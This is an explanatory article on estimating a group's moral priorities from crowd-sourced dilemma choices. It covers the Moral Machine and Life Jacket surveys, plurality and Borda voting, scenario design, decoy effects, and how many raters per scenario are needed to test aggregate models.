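# Learning a Group's Moral Priorities from Crowd-Sourced Choices: Methods and Their Limits

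## What it means to learn a group's moral priorities from choices

Learning a group's moral priorities from crowd-sourced choices means estimating what many people, taken together, would put first when a decision cannot serve everyone. Researchers show people short moral scenarios, usually online, and ask them to choose between the outcomes or rank them. They then build statistical models from the answers and use the models to predict the same people's answers to scenarios that none of them has seen. The field draws on machine learning, moral psychology and social choice theory, which studies how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Most of its evidence comes from imagined emergencies (a self-driving car about to hit someone, a crashing plane with one life jacket) and from studies of how to allocate donated kidneys.

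The life jacket makes the easiest first example. An aircraft is going down with several people on board, one life jacket is left, and an outside observer has to say who should get it. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues, in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, put dilemmas of this kind to 673 people. A smaller, invented version has three passengers:

| Passenger | Age | Health | Survival chance added by the jacket |
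|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | great | 10 points |
| B | 34 | small problems | 40 points |
| C | 61 | moderate problems | 30 points |

Each passenger is an *alternative*, meaning one of the options. The three passengers shown together form a *scenario*, and the properties recorded in the columns are *features*. A person who answers is a *rater*, though much of the literature uses "voter", "agent" or "participant".

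Suppose five raters rank the passengers. Raters 1, 2 and 3 put A first, B second and C last. Raters 4 and 5 put B first, C second and A last. The five rankings form a *preference profile*, and a *voting rule* is any procedure that picks a winner from such a profile.

Under *plurality*, the alternative with the most first places wins. A has three and B has two, so A gets the jacket. The *Borda count* gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a rater ranks below it, and adds up the points over all raters. With m alternatives, a first place is worth m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place nothing. A gets 2 points from each of three raters, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C has a total of 2, so B has the most points and gets the jacket.

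Both counts use the same rankings. Plurality counts only each rater's first choice, so A's last place in two rankings doesn't affect the result. Borda counts the full rankings, but it gives the jacket to B even though three of the five raters would have given it to A. Its result also depends on C, whom no rater would save first. Without C on the plane, A beats B by 3 points to 2. *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Procaccia and Singh, 2026), treats this as a known defect. B and C are "clones", meaning that no rater ranks anyone between them, and removing one clone should not shift the win from the pair to someone outside it.

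Plurality is open to the same complaint on other profiles, and it can also elect an alternative that most voters rank last. In another of Procaccia and Singh's examples, with five voters and four alternatives, the plurality winner has two first places and three last places, and it beats a rival that every voter ranks first or second. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued over such cases in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the modern theory suggests that no single method is best in all situations. With only two alternatives, plurality and Borda agree, because a first place is worth one point under both.

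### Why the answers need a model

The five raters will not be available to ask at every emergency, and the passengers will be new ones. With features taken as whole numbers, the ranges in the Life Jacket survey allow about 19.6 million different people, including implausible combinations, and more than 10^21 different groups of three. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) points out that the number of possible alternatives is infinite once a feature such as age varies continuously. No survey can cover them all, but answers about some alternatives can be extended to others through the features they share.

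Suppose the example also includes a fourth passenger, D, a terminally ill boy of twelve whose chance of survival would rise by 45 points with the jacket. No rater has judged D, but the answers of raters 1 to 3 fit the rule "youngest first", and those of raters 4 and 5 fit "largest gain first". If the raters follow these rules, raters 1 to 3 would rank the four passengers A, D, B, C, and the other two would rank them D, B, C, A. D then wins the Borda count with 12 points, against 9 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C.

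The ranking A, B, C also fits the rule "healthiest first", since the youngest passenger in the original scenario happened to be the healthiest. If raters 1 to 3 were following that rule, they would rank D last. The Borda scores would then be 10 for B, 9 for A, 6 for D and 5 for C, and the jacket would go to B. Plurality gives it to A under either rule. Because we cannot tell from a single ranking which rule raters followed, surveys give each rater a series of scenarios and vary the features separately, so that some young people are ill and some old people are healthy.

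A voting rule combines every rater's ranking of the same alternatives. When raters have answered questions about different passengers, a model must first generalise from their answers to predict how each would rank the same alternatives.

Researchers first write the scenarios and collect answers, ideally including some *shared scenarios*, which several raters answer with identical alternatives. They then fit an *individual model* to each rater's answers to predict how that rater would choose in other scenarios. Next they combine the individual models into an *aggregate model*, which gives one choice or ranking for the whole group. They may average the models into one, or have each model cast a predicted vote. Finally, they test the result on the shared scenarios by applying the voting rule to the raters' real rankings and comparing the real winner with the predicted one. For the five raters,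 a test would mean asking them about D. An early mistake may or may not affect the result. For example, misreading the motive of raters 1 to 3 changes the Borda winner but not the plurality winner.

### Where the idea came from

Two position papers set out most of the ideas involved. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) asked whether ethical principles could enter a joint decision by people and machines as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent. They looked to voting theory for part of the answer, but noted that it would need adapting. An election has many voters and few candidates, and the candidates have no internal structure, whereas in these systems the candidates may far outnumber the voters and each is a combination of features. Greene and colleagues did not propose that learned models should vote, and they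 were wary of relying only on pooled preferences, since the outcome might break an ethical principle or a safety constraint.

The proposal to let models vote appears a year later, in Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collecting human judgments on them and training a model to generalise. In deciding who should receive a kidney, the features might include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. They admitted that even in so narrow a field it is hard to settle which features should count, such as whether a patient has given a large sum to medical research. Where people disagree, they wrote, a system could aggregate their values, for instance by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote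 over the relevant alternatives". They also mention using only the values that everyone shares.

Conitzer and colleagues also responded to the worry that a machine trained on human judgments could never do better than humans. They suggested that individuals' idiosyncratic moral mistakes may cancel out when many people's views are combined, making the aggregate morally better than any individual. This is plausible for idiosyncratic mistakes, but a bias that most of the raters share does not cancel out, and combining their views may well entrench it.

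The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the MIT Media Lab put online on 23 June 2016. Awad and Dsouza write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the group meant it only as a companion survey to a paper coming out that day, and that the site crashed within thirty minutes. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *Nature* in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

A visitor to the site sees a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and chooses between two outcomes to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. An alternative here is a whole outcome, in which one group of one to five characters lives and another dies. The site draws the characters from a cast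 of twenty that includes a pregnant woman, doctors, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Each session has thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them target six dimensions, two for each: the characters' gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. Each of these twelve also randomly varies which group survives if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, which makes nine factors in all. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random.

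Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Their accepted manuscript reports over 2.3 million people. Rahwan.me's *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, a page by one of the site's creators, gives a later total of more than 100 million decisions.

The scale is a little misleading for learning a group's priorities. The *Nature* figures give about 17 decisions per person, not much more than one session, so a model of any single rater has little data to learn from. The twelve targeted dilemmas come from a space of roughly 26 million. If the decisions were spread evenly, each dilemma would get about one and a half, far too few to establish what a group chose in any one of them. And because every dilemma has two options, the data cannot show a case like that of A and B, where the winner depends on the voting rule.

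### Describing, predicting and deciding

Someone who asks what the five raters want as a group might be trying to report that three of them put the youngest passenger first, predict whom they would choose if D came aboard, or give somebody the jacket on their behalf. All three tasks use the same answers, but each has a different standard for getting it right.

Awad and colleagues mainly describe the choices respondents made. For each factor, they measure how much it changes the probability that respondents spare a character, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Being young rather than elderly raises that probability by 0.49. Because each choice spares one group and kills the other, respondents spared the younger side about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer are about as strong. This kind of description is accurate only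 if the sample represents the group, and visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves. An average can also hide real differences. For example, the preference for the young is much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in the rest of the data.

A model's predictions need to be tested on choices it has not used. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the first eight judgments in a Moral Machine session and used it to predict the last five. These predictions were about individuals, and the paper expressly leaves aside how to combine them into a decision. Predicting a group's decision also requires choosing a voting rule, because the correct answer depends on the rule. For the original three passengers, a forecast of "A" is correct under plurality but wrong under Borda, even with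 perfect knowledge of all five raters.

Conitzer and colleagues point to another case where the aims conflict. People answer the same dilemma differently when its wording or its position in the series changes. A system meant to mirror or predict human judgment has to reproduce those shifts, while a system meant to make coherent judgments may have to avoid them because they can make its decisions worse.

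Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people to build a voting-based system that chooses an outcome for the car. They argue that such data can serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions", but reserve the system for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter. Awad and colleagues are more cautious about their own results, and write that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". The only official code they could compare their results with, published by a German ethics commission in 2017, prohibits any distinction by age, although the preference based on age was among the strongest they measured.

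## Writing the scenarios and choosing between pairs and larger sets

Researchers writing moral scenarios must decide how many features may differ between the alternatives. In a *contrast scenario*, the alternatives differ on only one feature. For example, both might be healthy women with no dependents, one aged 20 and the other 60. In a *random scenario*, a program draws each alternative's features separately, so the alternatives usually differ on several. Researchers must also decide how many alternatives to show together and whether to ask for a full ranking or only a favourite, and all these choices limit what any later model can learn.

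### Contrast and random scenarios

Each of the twelve targeted dilemmas in a Moral Machine session contrasts two groups of characters. For a gender dilemma, the site picks one to five female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side, so a female doctor faces a male doctor and a girl faces a boy. For an age dilemma, it matches each character with an older one of the same gender. For a dilemma about numbers, it puts the same group on both sides and adds characters to one.

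This keeps the analysis simple because everything else about the two sides either matches or varies at random, so differences in legality or in who sits inside the car balance out over many answers. Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 for youth, which is the share of young groups spared minus the share of elderly groups spared. The result still depends on the mix of dilemmas. Until late in the project, the young always faced the old and men always faced women. Awad and colleagues estimate that if dilemmas between similar groups (men against men, for instance) had equal weight in the data, the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species would be half as large. The effect of age would drop to about 0.25 even though people's preferences had not changed.

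Contrasts also reveal little about some trade-offs. Because an age dilemma holds gender fixed, respondents never have to choose between a young man and an old woman in any of the twelve targeted dilemmas. Contrasts on a single feature also can't show an *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Suppose a rater saves the younger of two healthy passengers nine times in ten, but chooses at random when both are terminally ill. The effect of youth is 0.8 among the healthy and zero among the ill, so with equal numbers of each scenario the average is 0.4, which describes neither case. Awad and colleagues could estimate interactions between character type and legality because the site varies both. To learn how age interacts with health, a researcher has to vary them together.

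Mohsin and colleagues composed the Life Jacket scenarios at random to capture how features depend on one another, and they argue that random groups are a better proxy for real cases. But random composition makes a single answer hard to interpret. If every value in their survey were equally likely, two random passengers would differ on 5.7 of the seven features on average, and the chance that they differed only in age would be about 1 in 290,000.

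With random scenarios, only a model fitted to many answers can separate the effects of the features, and each rater gives few answers. A model with one weight for each of the 7 features and one for each of the 21 pairs of features has 28 weights, while the survey yields only 30 pairs of alternatives per rater. Random scenarios therefore let researchers estimate interactions between features for the whole group, but hardly for any one person.

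### The Life Jacket survey

Mohsin and colleagues recruited 700 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, between October and December 2020. They excluded 27 for noisy data, leaving 673. Each worker earned $0.85 for a task advertised at five to seven minutes, or roughly $7.30 to $10.20 an hour. The advertised time allowed at most 18 to 25 seconds per scenario. Workers could live anywhere. About two-thirds were men, 28% had completed college, and the most common age group was 30 to 39. Mohsin and colleagues warn that the sample does not represent any specific population.

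Seven features describe each passenger:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Age | 5 to 72 |
| Gender | male, female |
| Health | great, small problems, moderate problems, terminally ill (less than three years left) |
| Income | low, middle, high |
| Dependents | 0 to 5 |
| Survival chance without the jacket | 1% to 40% |
| Survival chance added by the jacket | 1 to 50 points |

A program generated 5,000 passengers in advance and left out unlikely combinations. Nobody under 15 could have dependents or a high income, and nobody over 65 could have more than three dependents. Each passenger's chance of survival with the jacket also had to be at least 41%.

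Such rules make the scenarios believable, but they also make some features correlated. The data contain no child with dependents, which does little harm because such children are rare. The survival rule causes a bigger problem because the people in the greatest danger tend to gain the most from the jacket. A passenger with a 1% chance of survival without it must gain at least 40 points, while one with a 40% chance may gain as little as one point. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the danger on a rater's choices from the effect of the gain when fitting a model.

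Each rater ranked the passengers in 17 scenarios: twelve with two passengers, four with three and one with four. The program drew most of these separately for each rater, but groups of raters shared one of the three-passenger scenarios and everyone saw the same four-passenger one. The raters then scored the importance of each feature from 0 to 10 and briefly explained their choices in writing.

### How rankings turn into pairs

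A ranking of m alternatives contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. When a rater ranks three passengers, we learn that the first beats the second, the first beats the third and the second beats the third. A ranking of four contains six pairs. For each Life Jacket rater the total is:

12 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 30

Over 673 raters this makes 20,190 pairs. The five rankings supply 18 of each rater's 30, so 17 screens do the work of 30.

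Those 18 pairs are weaker evidence than 18 separate answers would be. If a rater ranks A over B and B over C, then A over C follows. Three separate pairwise questions about A, B and C have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, but a ranking has only 3! = 6 possible orders because it cannot contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With four alternatives, there are 64 possible sets of answers and 24 possible rankings.

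Errors also come in clusters. A rater who misreads one person's health in the four-passenger scenario may get three of its six pairs wrong, so an analyst who treats the 30 pairs as independent observations will be too confident in the results. One person's answers also tend to resemble each other, so Awad and colleagues treat each respondent's answers as a cluster when they calculate margins of error. Anyone testing a model on rankings should also hold back whole scenarios. Otherwise they may train the model on A over B and B over C, then test it on A over C, which follows from the other two.

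Cycles also help researchers spot careless answers, because a rater who answers three linked pairs by tossing a coin produces a cycle one time in four. Rankings don't allow this check, since they can't contain cycles. The Life Jacket pairs don't allow it either, because random draws from 5,000 passengers almost never give one rater three linked pairs.

### When a third alternative changes the comparison

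Larger sets require fewer screens, show how a rater ranks several people, and resemble emergencies in which more than two people are in danger. But adding a third passenger may change how the rater compares the other two.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the assumption that this does not happen. As *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* defines it, adding an alternative should leave the relative odds of the original ones unchanged:

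P(A from {A, B}) / P(B from {A, B}) = P(A from {A, B, C}) / P(B from {A, B, C})

Suppose a rater picks A over B 60% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 2. If C is added and chosen 20% of the time, independence requires those odds to stay the same, which gives A 48% and B 32%. A weaker condition, *regularity*, requires only that adding C not increase the share of either A or B. A result of 55% for A and 25% for B would violate independence but satisfy regularity. An increase to 65% for A would violate both.

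In the five-rater example, adding C changed the Borda winner even though no rater changed their ranking of A and B. Here the rater's own comparison changes, and a voting rule cannot undo that.

The best-known violation of regularity is the *attraction effect*. Researchers offer two options, each better than the other in one respect, and add a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them. Few people choose the decoy, but more people now choose the option that beats it.

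*Ethical choice reversals* (Hao and Lewis, 2024) looked for this effect in moral choices. Its first ethical experiment asked students to choose a rescue plan after a hurricane. In one problem, plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33, so both save about ten people on average. One version adds a third plan that is plainly worse than A (a 40% chance of saving 22 people), and another adds one that is plainly worse than B (a 25% chance of saving 33). Both versions have three options, so a difference in students' choices between them cannot come from the number of options.

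Each student answered both versions. A student who chose A beside A's decoy and B beside B's decoy had switched in the predicted direction. Carelessness would produce as many switches in the opposite direction, so Hao and Lewis report the share of switches in the predicted direction, where 0.5 means no effect. Among 51 students, the share was 0.84 for decoys worse in one respect and 0.76 for decoys worse in both. For control decoys, which were worse than both A and B, it was 0.33, with a margin of error that included 0.5. Most students kept the same choice throughout, and switches in the predicted direction made up only about 10 to 15% of the paired answers.

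Two larger experiments with American adults used other dilemmas, many of them with features that have no numbers. Participants chose which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail, for example, or whether to pay more for a laptop from a company that treats its workers well. The results were uneven:

| | 475 participants | 456 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in the predicted direction, as a share of paired answers | 22–23% | 9–10% |
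| Switches in the opposite direction | 15–23% | 4–5% |
| Predicted share of switches, laptop | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Predicted share of switches, boots | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Predicted share of switches, prisoner's motive against risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The last three rows cover decoys that were worse in one respect. Decoys that were worse in both respects had no overall effect, because the 475 participants switched equally often in each direction. Hao and Lewis widened the price gaps between the products for the later experiment, which probably explains the jump for laptops and boots. Explaining decoys to some participants beforehand made no measurable difference.

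Hao and Lewis attribute part of the differences between dilemmas to disagreement about what counts as worse. Following the majority in a pilot survey, they assumed that robbing someone to help a sick child is more forgivable than robbing someone to help a sick parent. A participant who thinks the opposite would see the intended decoy as the better option. A simulation based on the 57 pilot participants' rankings reproduced much of the variation between dilemmas.

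Other evidence is also mixed. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) reports no attraction effect in choices between lotteries, and cites three marketing studies that found none when products came without numerical descriptions. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, however, tested a dilemma in which most people think it wrong to push a heavy person to their death, and found that adding irrelevant options raised people's ratings of pushing. Expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than lay people.

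The risk from decoys looks small for the Life Jacket rankings. If the features are treated as independent, roughly one in eight three-passenger scenarios contains a passenger who is no better than another on any feature. In Hao and Lewis's last experiment, switches in the predicted direction exceeded switches in the opposite direction by about five percentage points. If such passengers changed one in twenty answers in the scenarios where they appear, fewer than 1% of all three-passenger answers would change. Other context effects could add to this, but nobody can measure them from the Life Jacket data because raters do not compare the same two passengers both with and without a third.

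A switch is not necessarily a mistake. Hao and Lewis suggest that people form noisy impressions of how good each option is, and that a decoy gives them another comparison to use. When 150 students chose between money gambles with the same structure, those who switched more often in the predicted direction chose gambles with higher expected winnings. This relationship did not appear in the rescue plans. Whatever the cause, a model that gives each passenger a single fixed value cannot reproduce a preference that depends on who else is on the plane.

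### When the added option is better

Decoys are inferior by design, but raters may prefer other added options to both originals. In that case, raters who must choose between the original two can't express what they want.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States whom self-driving cars should save. Among participants who had to favour either men or women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. Awad and colleagues replied that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. Less flattering wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but it cannot account for the large majority on gender, where support was still 92.6%.

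A more recent comparison used many more dilemmas and far fewer people. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, wrote two-option and four-option versions of 307 dilemmas. About half came from film plots and half concerned decisions by AI systems. The four-option version adds a compromise, which keeps a central aim of each side, and a "reframed" option, which changes the terms of the conflict, for instance by bringing in a person left out of the original options. The group chose one of the added options in 188 of the 307 dilemmas (61%), the compromise in 111 and the reframed option in 77.

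The values behind the choices also shifted, but only by a few points. In the film dilemmas, options that expressed wisdom gained 5.8 percentage points, while justice and truthfulness each lost more than three. Some of this shift must reflect what the writers put into the new options. Human participants favoured an added option almost as often when a person had written it (60% of dilemmas) as when the language model GPT-5 had (62%). The 15 language models that answered the same questions chose human-written additions in 41% of dilemmas and GPT-5's additions in 82%. Authorship may not fully explain this gap, because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas.

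Choi and colleagues had a very small human sample of 31 people, aged 19 to 34, and only five of them answered each dilemma. With four options, two votes can be enough for an option to lead, and the researchers set aside cases without a clear majority for review. Separate groups answered the two versions, so the study cannot show that any individual changed their mind. A larger experiment that Choi and colleagues cite does support the popularity of compromise. Guzmán and colleagues (2022) gave war dilemmas to 1,745 participants, and 71% chose an intermediate option at least once.

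How much it matters to leave out a compromise depends on the decision. People can't divide a life jacket, so a survey about who should get one doesn't need a compromise option. A kidney allocation policy, however, could give some weight to waiting time and some to expected benefit. If a survey offered only a policy based on waiting time and one based on expected benefit, raters couldn't choose a mix of the two, which many might prefer.

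### Pairs, a ranking or a single pick

For three passengers, the formats compare as follows:

| Format | Screens | Pairs learned | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate pairs | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| One ranking | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| One pick from three | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Separate pairs suit a study of how much one feature matters, or a real decision with only two outcomes, such as swerving or staying on course. No third alternative can distort the comparison, and pairs that share an alternative let researchers look for cycles. Pairs can't be used to compare plurality with Borda, since both rules give the same result when there are only two alternatives.

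A ranking makes more sense when researchers want to model each rater from a few screens or plan to use the Borda count. But ranking is more work for the rater, since a screen showing four passengers with seven features each holds 28 facts. People may well choose the lower places less carefully than the first.

If only the winner matters, as under plurality, asking raters to pick one of three is enough. They don't have to order people they see no difference between, and their picks can reveal disagreement within the group that would not show up in pairs. But the order of the other two remains unknown, so researchers cannot compute a Borda score from these picks.

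A mixture like the Life Jacket survey's is a sensible default when the final use is undecided. It would be better if some raters also compared the same A and B twice, first as a pair and then with a third passenger who varies from rater to rater. Researchers could then measure the context effect in their own data instead of relying on an estimate from studies of hurricanes and laptops.

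## Giving the same scenario to separate groups of raters

Random scenarios give researchers plenty of data for fitting models, but no way to test a prediction about a group. If every rater sees different passengers, each scenario has only one answer, and nobody knows whom the other raters would have saved. Researchers can still test a model of one rater by holding back some of that rater's answers, but to test an aggregate model they need multiple raters to answer the same scenarios.

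The Moral Machine data lack scenarios that were given to separate groups of raters. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which outcome their 1.3 million voters would collectively choose in any given dilemma. They therefore tested the learning step on simulated voters whose preferences they had set. On the real data, they tested only whether averaging the voters' models changes the winner. Because that test compares models only with other models, a system could pass it even if its model of every voter were wrong.

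Datasets for training chatbots have had the same gap. They record which of several replies to a prompt a person prefers, and often only one person judges the replies to each prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a dataset in which at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, partly so that researchers could study voting methods on real disagreements.

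### The Life Jacket groups

Mohsin and colleagues divided their raters into 28 disjoint groups, meaning that no rater belonged to two of them, and gave each group its own scenario with three passengers. With the four-passenger scenario that everybody answered, each rater's 17 scenarios were of four kinds:

| Scenario | Number per rater | Who else answers it | Pairs learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random passengers | 12 | nobody | 12 |
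| Three random passengers | 3 | nobody | 9 |
| Three passengers, shared | 1 | the rest of the group | 3 |
| Four passengers, shared | 1 | all other raters | 6 |

Groups of 25 would account for all 700 people recruited, and after the 27 exclusions the average is 24. Each group's scenario yields a real preference profile of about 24 rankings, from which anyone can calculate the plurality and Borda winners. Including the scenario that everyone answered, there are 29 known group choices.

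Mohsin and colleagues use these 29 scenarios as test data and fit their models to everything else. Testing uses 9 of each rater's 30 pairs, which leaves 21 for learning that rater's priorities.

### The Titanic passengers

For the scenario that everyone answered, Mohsin and colleagues used a public list of passengers on the *Titanic*. They wanted a real case in which to compare their models' predictions with the rule "women and children first". To find four typical passengers they used *k-means clustering*, a method that sorts records into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each record to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. With k = 4, the cluster centres gave these passengers:

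| Passenger | Age | Gender | Income | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | male | low | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | male | low | 0 |
| 3 | 52 | female | high | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | female | high | 0 |

Mohsin and colleagues based each passenger's income level on ticket class and number of dependents on the number of travelling companions. The list has no data on health or survival chances, so they made these the same for all four passengers. Each is in great health and has a 32% chance of survival with the jacket and none without it.

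These passengers break the survey's rules for randomly generated passengers. In the random scenarios, a five-year-old could not have a high income, and no passenger's chance of survival with the jacket was below 41%. The survival chances probably do little harm because they are the same for everyone, but a model fitted to the random scenarios has no data on high-income children.

The scenario also looks easy. The girl is the youngest of the four passengers, and she shares the top income level and her gender with only one other. Of the features that differ, only the number of dependents clearly favours someone else. All the models predicted the group's choice correctly. Mohsin and colleagues think this may be due to the large number of raters, but a scenario that strongly favours one passenger could produce the same result.

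### How often a small group gets the majority right

Suppose that 60% of a population would give the jacket to A and 40% to B. A random group of 25 people finds the right majority if at least 13 of them choose A:

P(right) = Σ (from k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k) ≈ 0.846

Here C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 25. Two separate groups reach the same result if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.846² + 0.154² ≈ 0.74, so about a quarter of the time, two groups drawn from the same population would give the jacket to different people.

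The same calculation for other splits shows how much depends on the size of the majority:

| Split in the population | 25 raters are right | Two groups of 25 agree | 673 raters are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 54% | 50% | 70% |
| 55–45 | 69% | 58% | 99.5% |
| 60–40 | 85% | 74% | almost always |
| 70–30 | 98% | 97% | almost always |

With the 60–40 split, fewer than one in ten million samples of 673 raters would favor the wrong passenger, so sampling error is negligible in the Titanic scenario unless opinion is nearly even. The error is much larger in the 28 group scenarios, and a third passenger increases it further by dividing the votes. If the population's first choices split 45–35–20, a group of 25 picks the population's top choice only about 70% of the time.

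The number of raters needed depends mainly on the margin. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, define the margin of victory as the smallest share of votes that would have to change for someone else to win. They prove that the required sample grows with one over the square of this margin and does not depend on the size of the population. To identify the winner correctly 95% of the time, a survey needs about 65 raters for a 60–40 split, 270 for 55–45 and 6,800 for 51–49. Under plurality, the number of alternatives doesn't affect the rate of growth. Under Borda, the required sample also grows with the logarithm of that number, but the effect is small with three or four passengers.

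Whether this error distorts a test depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Mohsin and colleagues predict what each group's own members chose together. The group is the whole electorate, so perfect models of the individual members would score 100%. But even a perfect single model of what the wider population wants would match only about 85% of groups of 25 on scenarios that split the population 60–40, and the other 15% would look like the model's mistakes.

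### More scenarios or more raters per scenario

Mohsin and colleagues could have divided their 700 recruits into more groups, such as 140 groups of five. This would have given them more scenarios to test a model on, but a less reliable result for each.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose every scenario has two alternatives, the population splits 60–40, and we want to distinguish a coin toss from a model that picks the population's favourite in 80% of scenarios. If a is the model's accuracy (here 0.8) and r is the probability that a group's majority picks the population's favourite, the model matches the group's majority with probability ar + (1 − a)(1 − r). A coin toss matches it half the time. The last column below shows the gap between the two match rates divided by the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance variation in the coin's match rate.

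| Raters per scenario | Scenarios | Model's expected score | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 56% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 140 | 61% | 2.6 |
| 25 | 28 | 71% | 2.2 |
| 700 | 1 | 80% | 0.6 |

Larger groups bring the model's score closer to its true accuracy of 80%, but they also leave fewer scenarios, which outweighs this benefit. To find out which of two models agrees with the majority more often, the best design here is to ask one rater about each scenario. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that Dorner and Hardt (2026) reach a similar conclusion for large budgets under particular assumptions about binary comparisons.

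With only one rater per scenario, however, researchers cannot observe a group's choice. They cannot tell whether plurality and Borda would pick different winners, or whether a passenger would win by 13 votes to 12 or by 25 to none. To find out, they have to pay for more raters per scenario.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found much the same division in the evaluation of AI systems. They simulated human ratings based on five real datasets, which covered toxic comments, offensive language, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. They also simulated two models, one that answers as the human raters do and one with added noise, and looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to tell the two apart. When they scored the models on agreement with the most common human answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. When they compared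 the whole spread of answers, the best number of raters per item was between 40 and 240, with 250 to 1,000 ratings in total.

The higher figures don't transfer well to moral scenarios. At 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover only one item. That is enough in the simulation because the items fitted to that dataset are nearly identical, whereas life jacket scenarios can differ in every feature. The best number of raters also depends on the choice of statistic. When the researchers looked for the narrowest margin of error instead, the best number for the spread of answers fell to between one and eight. They note that they have not tested their results by collecting new data.

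Based on the simulations, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* using more items to measure agreement with the majority and more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion. The Life Jacket groups have more than ten raters per scenario, but they judged few scenarios, and 28 results leave a standard error of about nine percentage points on any score near 50%.

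These simulations treat every rating as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using a set of toxic comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20, and found that the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart rose two- to fivefold. The Life Jacket design largely avoids this problem because each rater belongs to one group, so an eccentric rater can affect only one of the 28 results, apart from the Titanic scenario.

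### Separating the group from the scenario

Disjoint groups have a drawback of their own. Suppose one group gives the jacket to a young passenger by 20 votes to 4, and another group, with different passengers, splits 12 to 12. The second scenario may be harder, or the second group may care less about youth. In symbols, the share of group g that chooses the leading passenger in scenario s is:

share = overall average + effect of scenario s + effect of group g + sampling error

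Because every group has its own scenario, the data contain only the sum of the two effects. No statistical method can separate them without further information or assumptions.

Random assignment justifies the assumption because it leaves only chance differences between the groups, so a researcher can attribute any difference too large to be chance to the passengers. Chance can still produce noticeable differences in groups this small. About two-thirds of the Life Jacket raters were men, so a random group of 24 would contain 16 men on average, and about one group in twenty would have fewer than 12 or more than 20.

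Mohsin and colleagues do not say how they divided the raters into groups. If they filled the groups in order of arrival, the differences could be larger. The survey ran for up to three months and was open to workers anywhere, so one group might have consisted mostly of people working during the morning in India and the next of people working during the morning in America.

The Titanic scenario offers a way to check, because all 28 groups answered it. For each group, we can calculate the share who put the five-year-old girl first. If the overall share were 60%, groups of 24 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 24), or 10 percentage points, so shares anywhere from 40% to 80% would be unremarkable. To test whether the groups vary more than this, let n_g be the size of group g, p_g its share and p the overall share, and calculate:

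Q = Σ n_g (p_g − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

If 28 randomly assigned groups differ only by chance, Q averages about 27 and exceeds 40 only about one time in twenty. A much larger value would mean that the groups really differ. Mohsin and colleagues don't report such a test, though their data allow it. The test would not be very sensitive. If the groups' true shares varied with a standard deviation of seven points, Q would exceed 40 only about half the time.

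### Common questions in educational testing

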